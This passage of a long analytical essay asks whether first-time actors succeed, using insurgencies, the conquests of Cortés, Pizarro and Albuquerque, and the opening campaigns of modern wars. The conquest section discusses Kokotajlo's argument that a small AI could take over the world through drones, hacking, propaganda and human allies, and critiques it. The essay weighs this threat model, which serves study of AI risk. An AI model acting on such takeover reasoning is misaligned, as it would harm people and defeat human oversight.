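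This fits Connable and Libicki's general finding that a government's defeat tends to speed up towards the end and often surprises observers. HTS had to be ready when the weakness appeared and notice that a limited offensive could become something bigger, and it did both. It is much less clear that HTS could have beaten the army Assad had in 2016, with his allies at full strength.

### Were the winners first-timers?

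These three movements had never overthrown a government before, but they were not beginners. Connable and Libicki name four insurgent victories that changed world history, in Cuba, China, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Adding Russia and Syria gives six famous winners, and it is easy to check what each could draw on.

| Victory | Earlier failure | Foreign state help | Veterans in the movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
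| Russia, 1917 | Revolution of 1905; July 1917 | Germany gave Lenin passage home, and money | Organisers from 1905; soldiers from the war |
| China, 1949 | City risings of 1927; loss of the southern bases in 1934 | Soviet Union | Officers from the Nationalist army |
| Cuba, 1959 | Moncada; the 1956 landing | No major sponsor | Bayo, as trainer |
| Cambodia, 1975 | Revolt of 1967 | North Vietnam, China | Fighters from the war against France |
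| Afghanistan, 1992 | Rising of 1975 | United States, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Deserters from the Afghan army |
| Syria, 2024 | Loss of Aleppo in 2016 | Turkey, mostly indirectly | Leaders who had fought in Iraq |

All six had failed before and had veterans, and five had help from a foreign state. Historians dispute some entries, such as how much German money reached the Bolsheviks and who directed the Cambodian revolt of 1967. The protesters who drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011, after about four weeks, were closer to first-timers, but their campaign was largely unarmed. Similar successes are hard to find among armed movements.

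That does not establish that experience caused the victories. Any movement that fights for a decade will have failed at something, and many losing movements had veterans too. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka fought for more than 25 years, became one of the most capable insurgent forces in the world, and lost completely in 2009. To know how much experience helps, researchers would have to compare the success rates of experienced and inexperienced groups, as they have done for groups with and without outside support.

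Outside support makes a large difference in those comparisons. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two-thirds of the decided conflicts in Connable and Libicki's data, and those whose sponsor had abandoned them won about one in five. RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016) summarises Seth Jones's study of 181 insurgencies since the Second World War, which also found that groups were most likely to lose when they brutalised civilians and failed to secure outside help. Some of the gap may arise because states prefer to back likely winners and drop losers. Still, a new group can gain outside support through its own cleverness only if it is skilled at diplomacy.

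Connable and Libicki found a weak tendency for governments to be more likely to win the longer an insurgency lasted. If insurgents learned faster than governments, their chances should instead improve over time. Perhaps governments learn at least as quickly, or perhaps the strongest insurgents win early and leave the weaker ones to fight the long wars. The data do not separate these explanations, but they don't support the idea that insurgents can count on winning if they survive.

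Lessons from one country may also fail in another. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, Castro's Argentine comrade, concluded from Cuba that a small band of rural fighters could itself create the conditions for a revolution, and he wrote a manual for doing so. Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that every Latin American uprising that followed the Cuban model failed. That is a little too sweeping, since Nicaragua's Sandinistas had Cuban training and won in 1979, though by then they relied heavily on urban uprisings. Guevara gave little weight in his theory to the urban network that had kept Castro supplied, or to how fragile Batista's army was.

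Guevara tested it himself in Bolivia from late 1966, with Cuban veterans. Few first-timers have had so much relevant experience. But many Bolivian peasants had already received land after the 1952 revolution, and hardly any joined him. American instructors, who had also studied Cuba, trained a Bolivian ranger battalion to hunt guerrillas. Its soldiers captured him in October 1967 and shot him the next day.

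## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century

Hernán Cortés had never commanded an army when he landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. Che Guevara, by contrast, lost in Bolivia despite having a manual on guerrilla warfare, veteran fighters and an earlier victory in Cuba.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue against the idea that taking over the world requires first being stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés brought down an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean.

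Kokotajlo thinks these men had only a modest lead in technology, since their soldiers could still be killed and their guns were slow and few. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left, although they would have known the country far better than he did. So he thinks the Spaniards were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy. He thinks it unlikely that one corner of Europe produced three geniuses at once, so he attributes the skill to experience. Spaniards and Portuguese had been dealing with unfamiliar peoples for decades, and the peoples they attacked had not.

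He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with only a tiny share of the world's resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, little information at the start, and infighting. He therefore argues that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people often suppose. The AI might need no new physical technology, only better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, and it could work through human followers as Cortés worked through allies.

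No AI would have any experience of takeover, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for the experience that helped the conquerors. That may be right, though the conquests can't test it, because by his own account the winners had that experience.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Two expeditions from Cuba had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 and heard rumours of a rich state inland. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose Cortés to lead a third, then tried to recall him, but Cortés sailed anyway. He was soon extremely lucky in finding interpreters. He found a shipwrecked Spaniard, Gerónimo de Aguilar, who had learned a Mayan language, and was then given a group of slaves that included Malintzin, a woman who spoke both that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Together they could translate between Spanish and Nahuatl.

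Cortés learned that the Totonacs on the coast resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, and he made them his first allies. In August 1519 he marched inland towards Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had never conquered and that seemed another likely ally. But the Tlaxcalans thought the Spaniards were Aztec vassals and attacked them. In 18 days of fighting Cortés lost about a fifth of his men and half of his horses. Then Tlaxcala's leaders offered peace, apparently because they thought the Spaniards would be useful against the Aztecs. If the Tlaxcalans had fought for another month, they would probably have ended the expedition.

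On 8 November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the island capital, where the emperor Moctezuma received him as a guest. Cortés wrote that he took Moctezuma hostage within days and ruled through him, though many modern historians think the seizure came later.

This arrangement lasted less than eight months. In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about 900 men to arrest Cortés. Cortés left a garrison in the capital under Pedro de Alvarado, attacked Narváez at night, and won over most of his soldiers with promises of riches. Meanwhile Alvarado massacred unarmed nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against him. Cortés marched back in and was besieged. Moctezuma died, with the Spaniards and Aztecs each blaming the other side, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out across the lake. Estimates of the dead range from 400 to 1,200 Spaniards and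 from 1,000 to 4,000 Tlaxcalans.

Tlaxcala took in the survivors, and Cortés made a new plan. A Spanish shipbuilder and Tlaxcalan labourers built 13 small warships to control the lake. A faction in Texcoco, formerly one of the Aztecs' two partner cities, changed sides and gave him a base on the shore. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out. When the siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 native allies, so at most 2% of his army was Spanish. On 30 June the defenders trapped one of his columns on a causeway and captured and sacrificed dozens of Spaniards. Many of his allies then went home for a time. The city surrendered on 13 August.

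In Mexico the plan to rule through a captive emperor failed completely, and Cortés won with an improvised siege that he could not have foreseen in 1519. The campaign is much better evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that the Spaniards learned quickly than for his claim that the conquerors' long-term plans worked. It also depended on an ally who gave the Spaniards time to learn.

### Peru, 1532 to 1572

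Pizarro had more experience and advice to draw on. He had spent about 30 years in the Americas and made two voyages down the Pacific coast in the 1520s that ended without a conquest. Before the third, he consulted Cortés, as Kokotajlo learned from a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests. Kokotajlo recorded his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading the book, then reported which ones it supported.

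The Inca rulers, by contrast, had heard nothing of the conquest of Mexico. They let Pizarro through their mountain defences. Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother, came to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca in November 1532 with a largely unarmed retinue, and the Spaniards ambushed them and captured him. For months his subjects obeyed the orders he gave from captivity. The Spaniards killed him in 1533, occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions that had opposed him, and installed another prince, Manco, as a puppet ruler.

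In 1536 Manco escaped, destroyed four Spanish relief columns and besieged Cuzco. The Spaniards there had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first but more than 4,000 later in the siege, after two of Manco's brothers had joined the Spanish side. The Spaniards held the city, and the conquerors then fought a civil war among themselves. The last Inca stronghold fell only in 1572, so Spain needed 40 years to secure the empire after Pizarro captured its emperor in an afternoon.

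### The ports of the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque's case matters to the argument because the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, searched, and found one. This supports his prediction less than it seems to, since a search for successful conquerors will find some however many others failed.

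Kokotajlo dates Albuquerque's plan to 1506, eight years after the first Portuguese ships reached India, and wrongly says he completed it by 1513. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it that November, and he captured Malacca in 1511. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, the year he died. Without Aden the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, which had been a central aim, and by mid-century large amounts of spice were again reaching Egypt by that route.

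Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Albuquerque took trading ports and did not overthrow civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. That is true, but a port is an easier target for a naval power than an inland empire, because ships can bring in supplies and evacuate the garrison. The Portuguese had a modest lead on land but a large one at sea, where Albuquerque most needed it. Their warships had heavy hulls and guns and could beat almost any other ship in the region.

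### The dispute over disease

Barnett mainly objected that epidemics destroyed the American empires, so strategy and technology mattered much less than Kokotajlo claimed. He pointed to Africa, where many societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas, yet Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases, and the invaders lacked protection against malaria.

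Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease, and that the death toll alone could not explain the American conquests either. If an attacker faces 10,000 times his own strength and an epidemic removes 90% of it, he still faces 1,000 times his strength. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people loses much more than a proportionate share of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Neither man could measure how much power a society keeps after such a loss, so the disagreement depended on the historical evidence.

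Kokotajlo at first conceded some ground, adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He had based the original on encyclopaedia articles, and after reading several long histories he withdrew the caveat and said that his first claims had been correct. He gave one reason in an exchange about *1493*, a book by the journalist Charles Mann that gives disease a large role. He noted that even in Mann's account smallpox arrives only after Moctezuma's death and the Spaniards' flight from the city, and that it struck Cortés's allies too.

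Kokotajlo seems to be mostly right about Mexico. The Spaniards had entered the capital, and for a time dominated its ruler, before anyone there had smallpox, and the epidemic killed Maxixcatzin, one of their strongest supporters in Tlaxcala. It may still have helped them a good deal in the siege. In Peru, by contrast, an epidemic that many historians identify as smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, and the war between two of his other sons left Pizarro with a divided empire and many potential allies. Kokotajlo's reading supports that account, so his caveat looks right for Peru. It weakens his argument only a little, since, as he pointed out, civil wars are common. Disease mattered much more after the conquests, when repeated epidemics killed most of the native population over the following century and made Spanish rule far harder to reverse.

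### Horses, steel and allies

Other critics thought that Kokotajlo underrated the weapons. Horses, steel blades and disciplined formations were old technologies in Europe and Asia, and some military historians argue that a Roman or Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages if it had crossed the ocean. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added the warships on the lake at Tenochtitlan, which he thought may have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs learned to counter some of these advantages but never mastered the pike, the best defence against cavalry.

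The historian Ross Hassig thinks these weapons did not give a few hundred Spaniards an overwhelming advantage. Matthew Restall, also a historian, says they helped the Spaniards survive until reinforcements, mostly native, arrived. This fits the events of 1520, when Cortés had all of his weapons and more Spaniards than he had landed with, but still lost the city.

Restall and others go further and treat the fall of Tenochtitlan as a war among Mesoamerican states in which the Spaniards were one party. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions as the Spaniards exploited everyone else's. To some extent, Tlaxcala's rulers did. They used Cortés to defeat their old enemy, the Aztecs, and may have steered him into the October 1519 massacre at Cholula, which had recently deserted Tlaxcala for the Aztecs. Tlaxcalans received privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples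 did not.

A critic who replied to *predictions questions about conquistadors* concluded that the Spaniards had conquered much less than people think. They had overthrown two young and unpopular empires with local help, and for generations they governed through local nobles. Kokotajlo answered that by this standard Alexander did not conquer Persia either, and that the important question is when the losers lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders out. That is a sensible test of lasting control, but it implies that the conquests took longer than they seem to have, since Manco still had a real chance of driving the Spaniards out of Peru in 1536, four years after Cajamarca.

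### The expeditions that failed

To show that he had not cherry-picked his cases, Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors' victories were not a few successes among many failed attempts. He supported this by observing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. His claim is true of empires that size, though that covers only two cases, but it is false of Spanish and Portuguese expeditions in general.

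| Expedition | Leader's earlier experience | Force | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aden, 1513 (Albuquerque) | Took Goa and Malacca | Over 1,000 | Scaling ladders broke; he withdrew |
| Florida, 1521 (Ponce de León) | Conquered Puerto Rico | About 200 | Defenders drove him off; he died of his wound |
| Coast of Georgia or South Carolina, 1526 (Ayllón) | Colonial judge | About 600 settlers | About 150 returned |
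| Yucatán, 1527–1535 (Montejo) | Sailed with Cortés | About 400 at first | Two invasions failed |
| Florida, 1528 (Narváez) | Helped to conquer Cuba | About 300 inland | Four reached Mexico, in 1536 |
| South-eastern North America, 1539–1543 (de Soto) | Captain under Pizarro | Over 600 | He died; about half reached Mexico |

The table is a selection, so it can't give a success rate. A single region gives a fairer picture. At least five Spanish expeditions failed in what is now the south-eastern United States before Spain founded its first lasting settlement there, St Augustine, in 1565. They include those of Ponce de León, Ayllón, Narváez, de Soto and, from 1559 to 1561, Tristán de Luna. In Yucatán, Montejo's son took the north in the 1540s, but an independent Maya kingdom survived further south until 1697. The Portuguese also failed on the mainland of China, where Ming fleets drove them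 off in 1521 and 1522.

Hernando de Soto's failure is the most informative. He had more than three times as many men as Pizarro took to Cajamarca, and over 200 horses against about 60. He had been at Cajamarca himself, and he used the same method of seizing local rulers. But in North America each captive ruled only a small territory, and there was no imperial capital to occupy, no tribute system to take over, and no large subject population that wanted its rulers overthrown. In October 1540 a captive chief led him to the fortified town of Mabila, where warriors attacked from hiding and wounded a large part of his force. The Maya were hard to conquer for much the same reason. The same critic describes them as more fragmented than the Aztecs and so more resilient.

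Some of the hardest targets are missing from the record because no conquest was attempted. In 1576 Francisco de Sande, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, proposed to conquer China with 4,000 to 6,000 men. Philip II refused, so the plan does not count as a failed attempt. So besides survivorship bias, the famous victories are also skewed towards places where someone thought conquest was worth trying.

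### What was new and what was practised

Much was new to Cortés. Neither he nor any other Spaniard had seen an American city the size of Tenochtitlan, he needed two interpreters to speak with the Aztecs, and many of his men had never been in a battle. His methods were much more familiar. Spaniards in the Caribbean had regularly captured local rulers, recruited their enemies, and used subjects from one conquest to help with the next, and Cortés brought about 200 native Cubans with him. Spain had also completed its conquest of the Canary Islands in 1496. Pizarro could draw on the same methods, his own decades in the Americas, and Cortés's example.

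Albuquerque was over 50 when the plan took shape, and he had already fought in Morocco and served in India. Portugal had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast since it took Ceuta in 1415. But the scale of the undertaking and the politics of each port were new to him.

Experience of this kind did not guarantee success, since four of the six leaders in the table had already taken part in a successful conquest. It may have mattered most when the other side had none. Kokotajlo later pointed to Japan, which had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders and had been warned by the Dutch before Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. The shogun, who held the real power, did not go to meet Perry, and Japan kept its independence. Kokotajlo does not rely heavily on this case, because Japan was also more united than the Inca empire and Perry had not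 come to conquer it. Atahualpa had no such warning, and he walked into an ambush much like those Spaniards had been laying in the Caribbean for a generation.

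## The opening campaigns of wars

Cortés improvised his siege of Tenochtitlan in the middle of a war, while a modern army can spend years preparing its next campaign. Its general staff, the officers who plan the country's wars, studies the likely enemy, buys weapons to suit its plan and practises with its own troops. But the real enemy never takes part in the exercises, so the opening campaign is the first full trial of the plan.

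An army can learn from exercises whether its ships load in the right order or how long a division needs to cross a river, but not whether a neighbouring state will join the enemy or what the enemy will do on the second day. The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in the Australian defence journal The Forge, thought the only thing less likely than a war was a war that starts in the way we expect.

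### The first battles of the United States Army

The United States has often gone to war with an army that had done little recent fighting. *America's First Battles, 1775-1965* (Heller and Stofft 2021, first published in 1986) collects historians' essays on the first significant battle or campaign of nine American wars. It covers ten battles because it includes one against Japan and one against Germany for the Second World War. According to *America's Disastrous First Battles* (Demers 2009), the book counts five of the ten as defeats. The losses below are approximate.

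| First battle | Result for the US Army | American losses | The war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long Island, August 1776 | Defeat | 1,000 captured | Won |
| Queenston Heights, October 1812 | Defeat | Over 900 captured | Drawn |
| Palo Alto and Resaca de la Palma, May 1846 | Victory | Under 60 killed | Won |
| Bull Run, July 1861 | Defeat | Almost 3,000 killed, wounded or missing | Won |
| San Juan Hill and El Caney, July 1898 | Victory | 1,400 killed or wounded | Won |
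| Cantigny, May 1918 | Victory | Over 1,000 killed or wounded, for one village | Won |
| Buna, November 1942 to January 1943 | Victory | Most of one division, largely through sickness | Won |
| Kasserine Pass, January to February 1943 | Defeat | Over 6,000 killed, wounded or missing | Won |
| Osan and the retreat to the Naktong, July 1950 | Defeat | Over 150 of the first 540 men engaged | Drawn |
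| Ia Drang, October to November 1965 | Victory | 300 killed | Lost |

Only one of the five victories, against Mexico in 1846, came without heavy losses. The United States lost none of the wars that began with the five defeats. The one war it lost, in Vietnam, began with a victory at Ia Drang, which the magazine American Heritage calls an accurate portent of the war's last battles. The Americans could recover from a bad start because they had time, money and usually an ocean between themselves and the enemy. Poland had none of these in 1939 and was conquered in its first campaign.

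Demers, a master sergeant at the US Army's academy for sergeants major, blames outdated doctrine, political pressure, poor command and poor training. At Queenston Heights the Americans, by his figures, outnumbered the defenders six to one. But the officer who should have led a second attack nearby refused to serve under a militia general, and New York militiamen who should have reinforced the first attack would not cross the river, saying they had no duty to fight on foreign soil. At Kasserine the army relied on the tank destroyer, a new, barely tested type of anti-tank unit, and German armour crushed it. The 1st Armored Division had spent its last five months before Africa on gunnery and small-unit drills, which did nothing to improve cooperation between tanks, infantry and aircraft. A brief fight against French troops in Morocco had also made the Americans overconfident, and may have left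 them worse prepared than if they had not fought at all.

The American attack at Cantigny went better. Its commanders adjusted their tactics to what the Allied and German armies had learned in nearly four years of fighting, and the attacking regiment practised on similar ground behind the lines. This kind of attack was new to the Americans, but the French who lent them tanks and guns had made many like it.

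In the book's closing essay, the historian John Shy argued that unprepared commanders and staffs were a greater weakness than unprepared soldiers. Hardly any of these commanders and staffs had practised handling large formations in a realistic exercise.

The air war over Vietnam is a rough test of how much realistic practice helps. From 1965 to 1968 the US Navy and the US Air Force each shot down a little over two North Vietnamese aircraft for every one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened the school now known as Top Gun, where pilots fought against instructors who flew like the enemy. The Air Force changed its training much less. Between 1970 and 1973 the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one, while the Air Force's stayed near two to one. The Navy also had a better missile by then, so the school doesn't explain all of the improvement.

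After Vietnam, the Pentagon talked about winning the first battle of the next war, as James Carafano writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Military's 5 Worst Defeats Ever*. The Army set up a training centre in the Californian desert where visiting brigades fight a resident mock enemy. In 1991, American units that had trained there overran Iraqi armoured divisions in a 100-hour ground war. This was a weak test of the training, because more than five weeks of bombing had already weakened the Iraqis.

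### How often the side that starts a war wins it

The American battles come from both wars that the United States started and wars that others forced on it. A state that starts a war chooses the time and usually has a plan ready, so its record is a better guide to how much preparation helps. The largest difficulty is deciding which state started each war. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, cover the 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and mostly treat the state that wanted to overturn the existing order as the initiator. One database they used instead lists the state that took the first military action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. To determine who won, they averaged the outcomes recorded in two databases.

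| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (part of the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Over the whole period, initiators won 55% of their wars, close to the success rate for coups. Some of the decline comes from the growing number of draws, but even among wars that one side won, the initiators' rate fell from about 78% before 1901 to about 45% after 1945. The decline appears under every combination of definitions that Lindley and Schildkraut tried, though its size varies.

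Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win them, and conclude that leaders miscalculate more than they used to. Another possibility is that winning has become harder. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, argues that invaders once had only to defeat an army but now have to subdue a whole population, often one that receives weapons from abroad. The two explanations overlap, because a leader who fails to notice that conquest has become harder has miscalculated.

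Wang and Ray (1994), in *Beginners and Winners*, studied only wars involving great powers since 1495 and found no such decline. Initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% of these wars in successive centuries. Great powers can usually pick weaker opponents, so their record probably overstates how often initiators in general win.

A large military advantage helps less than one might expect. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of their wars, and 76% when only two states fought. Since 1945, initiators with this advantage have won only 42%. Strong initiators did worst when other states joined after the first day, winning two of the nine wars in which someone joined the defender. The sample is small, but it suggests that planners often misjudge what third countries will do, which no army can rehearse.

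Democracies do much better, winning about 80% of the wars they fight, according to *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam 2010, first published in 2002). *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) explains that elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they tend to start only wars they are very confident of winning. Open debate and franker generals also give them better information. Michael Desch, Alexander Downes and other political scientists dispute the statistics and several of the cases. If Reiter is right, some of the democracies' advantage comes from avoiding wars they would probably lose, and an actor who copied their caution would have a higher success rate without fighting any better.

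### Surprise

Most major wars between 1939 and 1980 began with a surprise attack. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2018) calls surprise the greatest combat multiplier, a factor that makes a force fight as if it were larger. The institute bases this on statistical work by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that surprise also lowers the attacker's casualties, raises the defender's and speeds up the advance.

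In Dupuy's models, the effect of surprise lasts three days and shrinks each day by a third of its initial size. If surprise doubles an attacker's strength on the first day, the bonus is 100% that day, 67% on the second, 33% on the third and nothing on the fourth. An attacker who is weaker without the bonus therefore has three days to do something the defender can't undo. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because analysts judged for themselves whether surprise in a given battle was complete, substantial or minor. The multiplier also applies to fighting strength rather than the probability of winning, and a surprised defender may be strong enough to win anyway.

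Surprise is easier to achieve than it sounds. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts uses cases from the mid-twentieth century to argue that intelligence services usually give warning, and that the attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe it. In 1941, for instance, Stalin dismissed many reports that Germany was about to invade.

### Dieppe, August 1942

On 19 August 1942 about 6,000 Allied soldiers, nearly 5,000 of them Canadian, attacked the French port of Dieppe. They meant to hold it for a few hours, destroy what they could and sail home. Their commanders also wanted to know whether an invading army could capture a port by direct assault. The Allies had raided the French coast before, but never on this scale or with tanks.

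The Canadians had rehearsed the landing twice in June on the coast of Dorset. The first time, landing craft put units ashore far from the right beaches and the tanks arrived more than an hour late, but the second exercise went better. In July bad weather forced the commanders to call off the raid. They revived it the following month with changes, such as commandos in place of paratroops, but the full force never rehearsed the revised version. The commanders had already given up the heavy bombing in the original plan, and the navy would not risk a battleship.

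During the crossing, landing craft on the eastern flank ran into a small German convoy, and the gunfire alerted the defenders there. At Puys, just east of the town, a Canadian battalion of about 550 men landed late, in daylight, below a sea wall, and fewer than 70 of them returned to England. On the main beach, about half of the tanks got over the sea wall, but concrete barriers kept them out of the streets, and many of the engineers sent to blow up the barriers died on the beach. Guns in the cliffs, which aerial photographs had not shown, fired along the beach. By early afternoon, when the raid ended, more than 900 Canadians had died and nearly 2,000 were prisoners.

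One part of the plan worked. No. 4 Commando, about 250 men, had the single task of destroying a gun battery west of the town. They had practised it repeatedly on a similar stretch of English coast, and they completed it that morning. Their job was much simpler than the Canadians', so their success doesn't prove that more rehearsal would have saved the main attack.

### Normandy, June 1944

After Dieppe, Allied planners gave up on taking a port on the first day and built two artificial harbours to tow across the Channel. They also arranged a far heavier bombardment and had engineers adapt tanks to clear mines, cross soft ground and break concrete. Lord Mountbatten, whose headquarters had organised the Dieppe raid, later claimed that every death there had saved at least ten in Normandy. Historians have disputed this, partly because officers already knew before Dieppe that a landing needs heavy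 fire support. Between Dieppe and Normandy, the Allies also landed in North Africa, Sicily and mainland Italy, and probably learned at least as much there. The Normandy landings were new in scale, but many of their commanders had already run a large landing.

The Allies prepared elaborately for the Normandy landings. The British government moved about 3,000 people from their homes around Slapton Sands in Devon so that American troops could practise on a beach like the one they would attack. German torpedo boats attacked the ships during one exercise, on 28 April 1944, and at least 749 Americans died, more than died landing on Utah Beach. Swimmers went ashore in Normandy at night to collect sand so that engineers could judge whether the beaches would support tanks.

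A British parachute battalion under Terence Otway built a full-size copy of the Merville gun battery and practised attacking it nine times. On the night of the attack, the aircraft scattered the battalion, and only about 150 of more than 600 men reached the meeting point. They attacked with a simplified plan and took the battery, then found that its guns were smaller than intelligence officers had believed.

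Rehearsal had not shown Otway's men what would happen to their own force on the way or what the enemy actually had, and both surprised them. At Omaha, the worst of the five beaches, crews launched 29 floating tanks towards the eastern half, and 27 sank in waves rougher than any they had trained in. Bombers above the clouds released their bombs too far inland, and more German troops held the beach than the Americans expected. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had postponed the invasion by a day because of the weather, and he carried in his wallet a note in which he took the blame in case it failed.

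By the end of 6 June about 156,000 Allied troops had landed, but they were behind schedule almost everywhere. The British had hoped to take Caen that day but did not take its northern half until 9 July. Planners had focused so much on getting ashore that few units had trained to fight among the thick hedgerows inland, where the Americans then spent weeks. The biggest unknown was how fast German tank divisions would arrive. An Allied deception plan helped a great deal by persuading the German command to keep strong forces near Calais for a second landing that never came.

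The Normandy force was about 26 times larger than the Dieppe force and controlled the air, so comparing the two landings does not show how much rehearsal helped. The comparison does suggest that the Allies learned mostly from smaller attempts whose failure they could recover from.

### Kyiv, 2022

Russia had less useful practice before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The northern force aimed to take Kyiv within days. Helicopters landed a few hundred paratroopers at Hostomel airport on the edge of the city, and transport aircraft were to follow with many more. Soviet forces had opened their occupations of Prague in 1968 and Kabul in 1979 in much the same way, and Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 with hardly any fighting.

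Ukrainian troops shot down several helicopters, counter-attacked and damaged the runway, so the transport aircraft never came. Russian ground columns captured the airport a day later but got stuck on the roads north of the city, short of fuel and under ambush. At the end of March Russia withdrew its troops from the Kyiv region. Lebow lists the invasion among his examples of serious miscalculation. The Russian planners had many precedents, but in those cases the local army had mostly not fought back.

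Secrecy made things worse because most Russian soldiers learned only a day or so in advance that they were going to war. They had taken part in large exercises near the border for months but could not prepare for the real plan. Reiter raises a related problem for democracies, where planning a war in secret cuts off debate that might expose a bad idea. Russia's secrecy didn't bring full surprise, because the American government had publicly predicted the invasion. Many officials in Kyiv and other European capitals doubted the warnings, as Betts's work would suggest.

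### Two recent operations that worked

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers on air bases deep inside Russia, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Lorries carried wooden cabins close to the bases, with small drones hidden under roofs that opened by remote control. Ukraine said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even by the lower estimate, the attack was a major success for such cheap weapons.

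Nobody had attacked an air force in this way before, but the Ukrainians were familiar with nearly every part of the method. They had used small drones at the front for three years, and a lorry bomb had damaged the bridge to Crimea in 2022. They planned for about 18 months and didn't have to hold any ground afterwards. One lorry burned before its drones could reach a fifth base. Russia no longer builds the types of bomber it lost, but it launched another large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities within the week.

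The United States carried out a comparable operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. Special forces, supported by more than 150 aircraft, raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York for trial. They had practised on a replica of his residence. No American died. The raid was a complete success if the aim was to seize Maduro, but much less of one at first if the aim was to replace his government, because his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days and most of his officials stayed in place.

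### When early success does not win the war

In *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz asks why some surprise attacks succeed spectacularly and then end in disaster for the attacker. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the standard example. Japanese pilots practised for months in a bay that resembled the target, and engineers adapted torpedoes to run in shallow water. The attack sank or damaged eight battleships, but it also brought the United States into the war at full strength, and Japan surrendered in 1945.

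Most datasets of wars record which side had achieved its military aims when the fighting stopped. Reiter points out that by this rule, Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 and Germany's conquests of Poland and France count as victories, though the victors lost all their gains within a few years. Judging wars by their long-term benefits would be fairer in such cases but much harder. Reiter's example of the difficulty is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which looked like a success that December, when soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, and like a disaster two years later.

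Lebow applies both tests to wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. Initiators won about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. He finds that leaders routinely plan only the first stage of a war, which is also the stage their armies can best rehearse.

The two results can also differ in the other direction. In October 1973 Egypt attacked Israeli positions across the Suez Canal after its soldiers had practised the crossing for years on similar stretches of water. The attack surprised Israel, and about 200 Egyptian soldiers died in the crossing, where planners had feared thousands of deaths. Within three weeks Israeli troops had crossed the canal themselves and surrounded an Egyptian army. But Lindley and Schildkraut note that President Anwar Sadat may never have expected a military victory, and that he wanted a war that would force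 a negotiation. By April 1982 Egypt had recovered all of the Sinai peninsula except one small disputed strip.

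## The first atomic bombs and the first flights of rockets

Engineers can learn a great deal about a new machine before switching it on, because uranium and rocket fuel behave the same way in a test as in use if the conditions are the same. An army, by contrast, can rehearse only against an imitation of its enemy.

Every state that has openly tested an atomic bomb produced a nuclear explosion on its first attempt, although one of those explosions was very weak. By several counts, about half of new rockets have failed on their first flight. A NASA count that also includes second flights and upgraded models gives a failure rate of about one in ten.

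### The Manhattan Project

The American government began the Manhattan Project in 1942. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction, and nobody had yet produced such a reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first that December, in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground.

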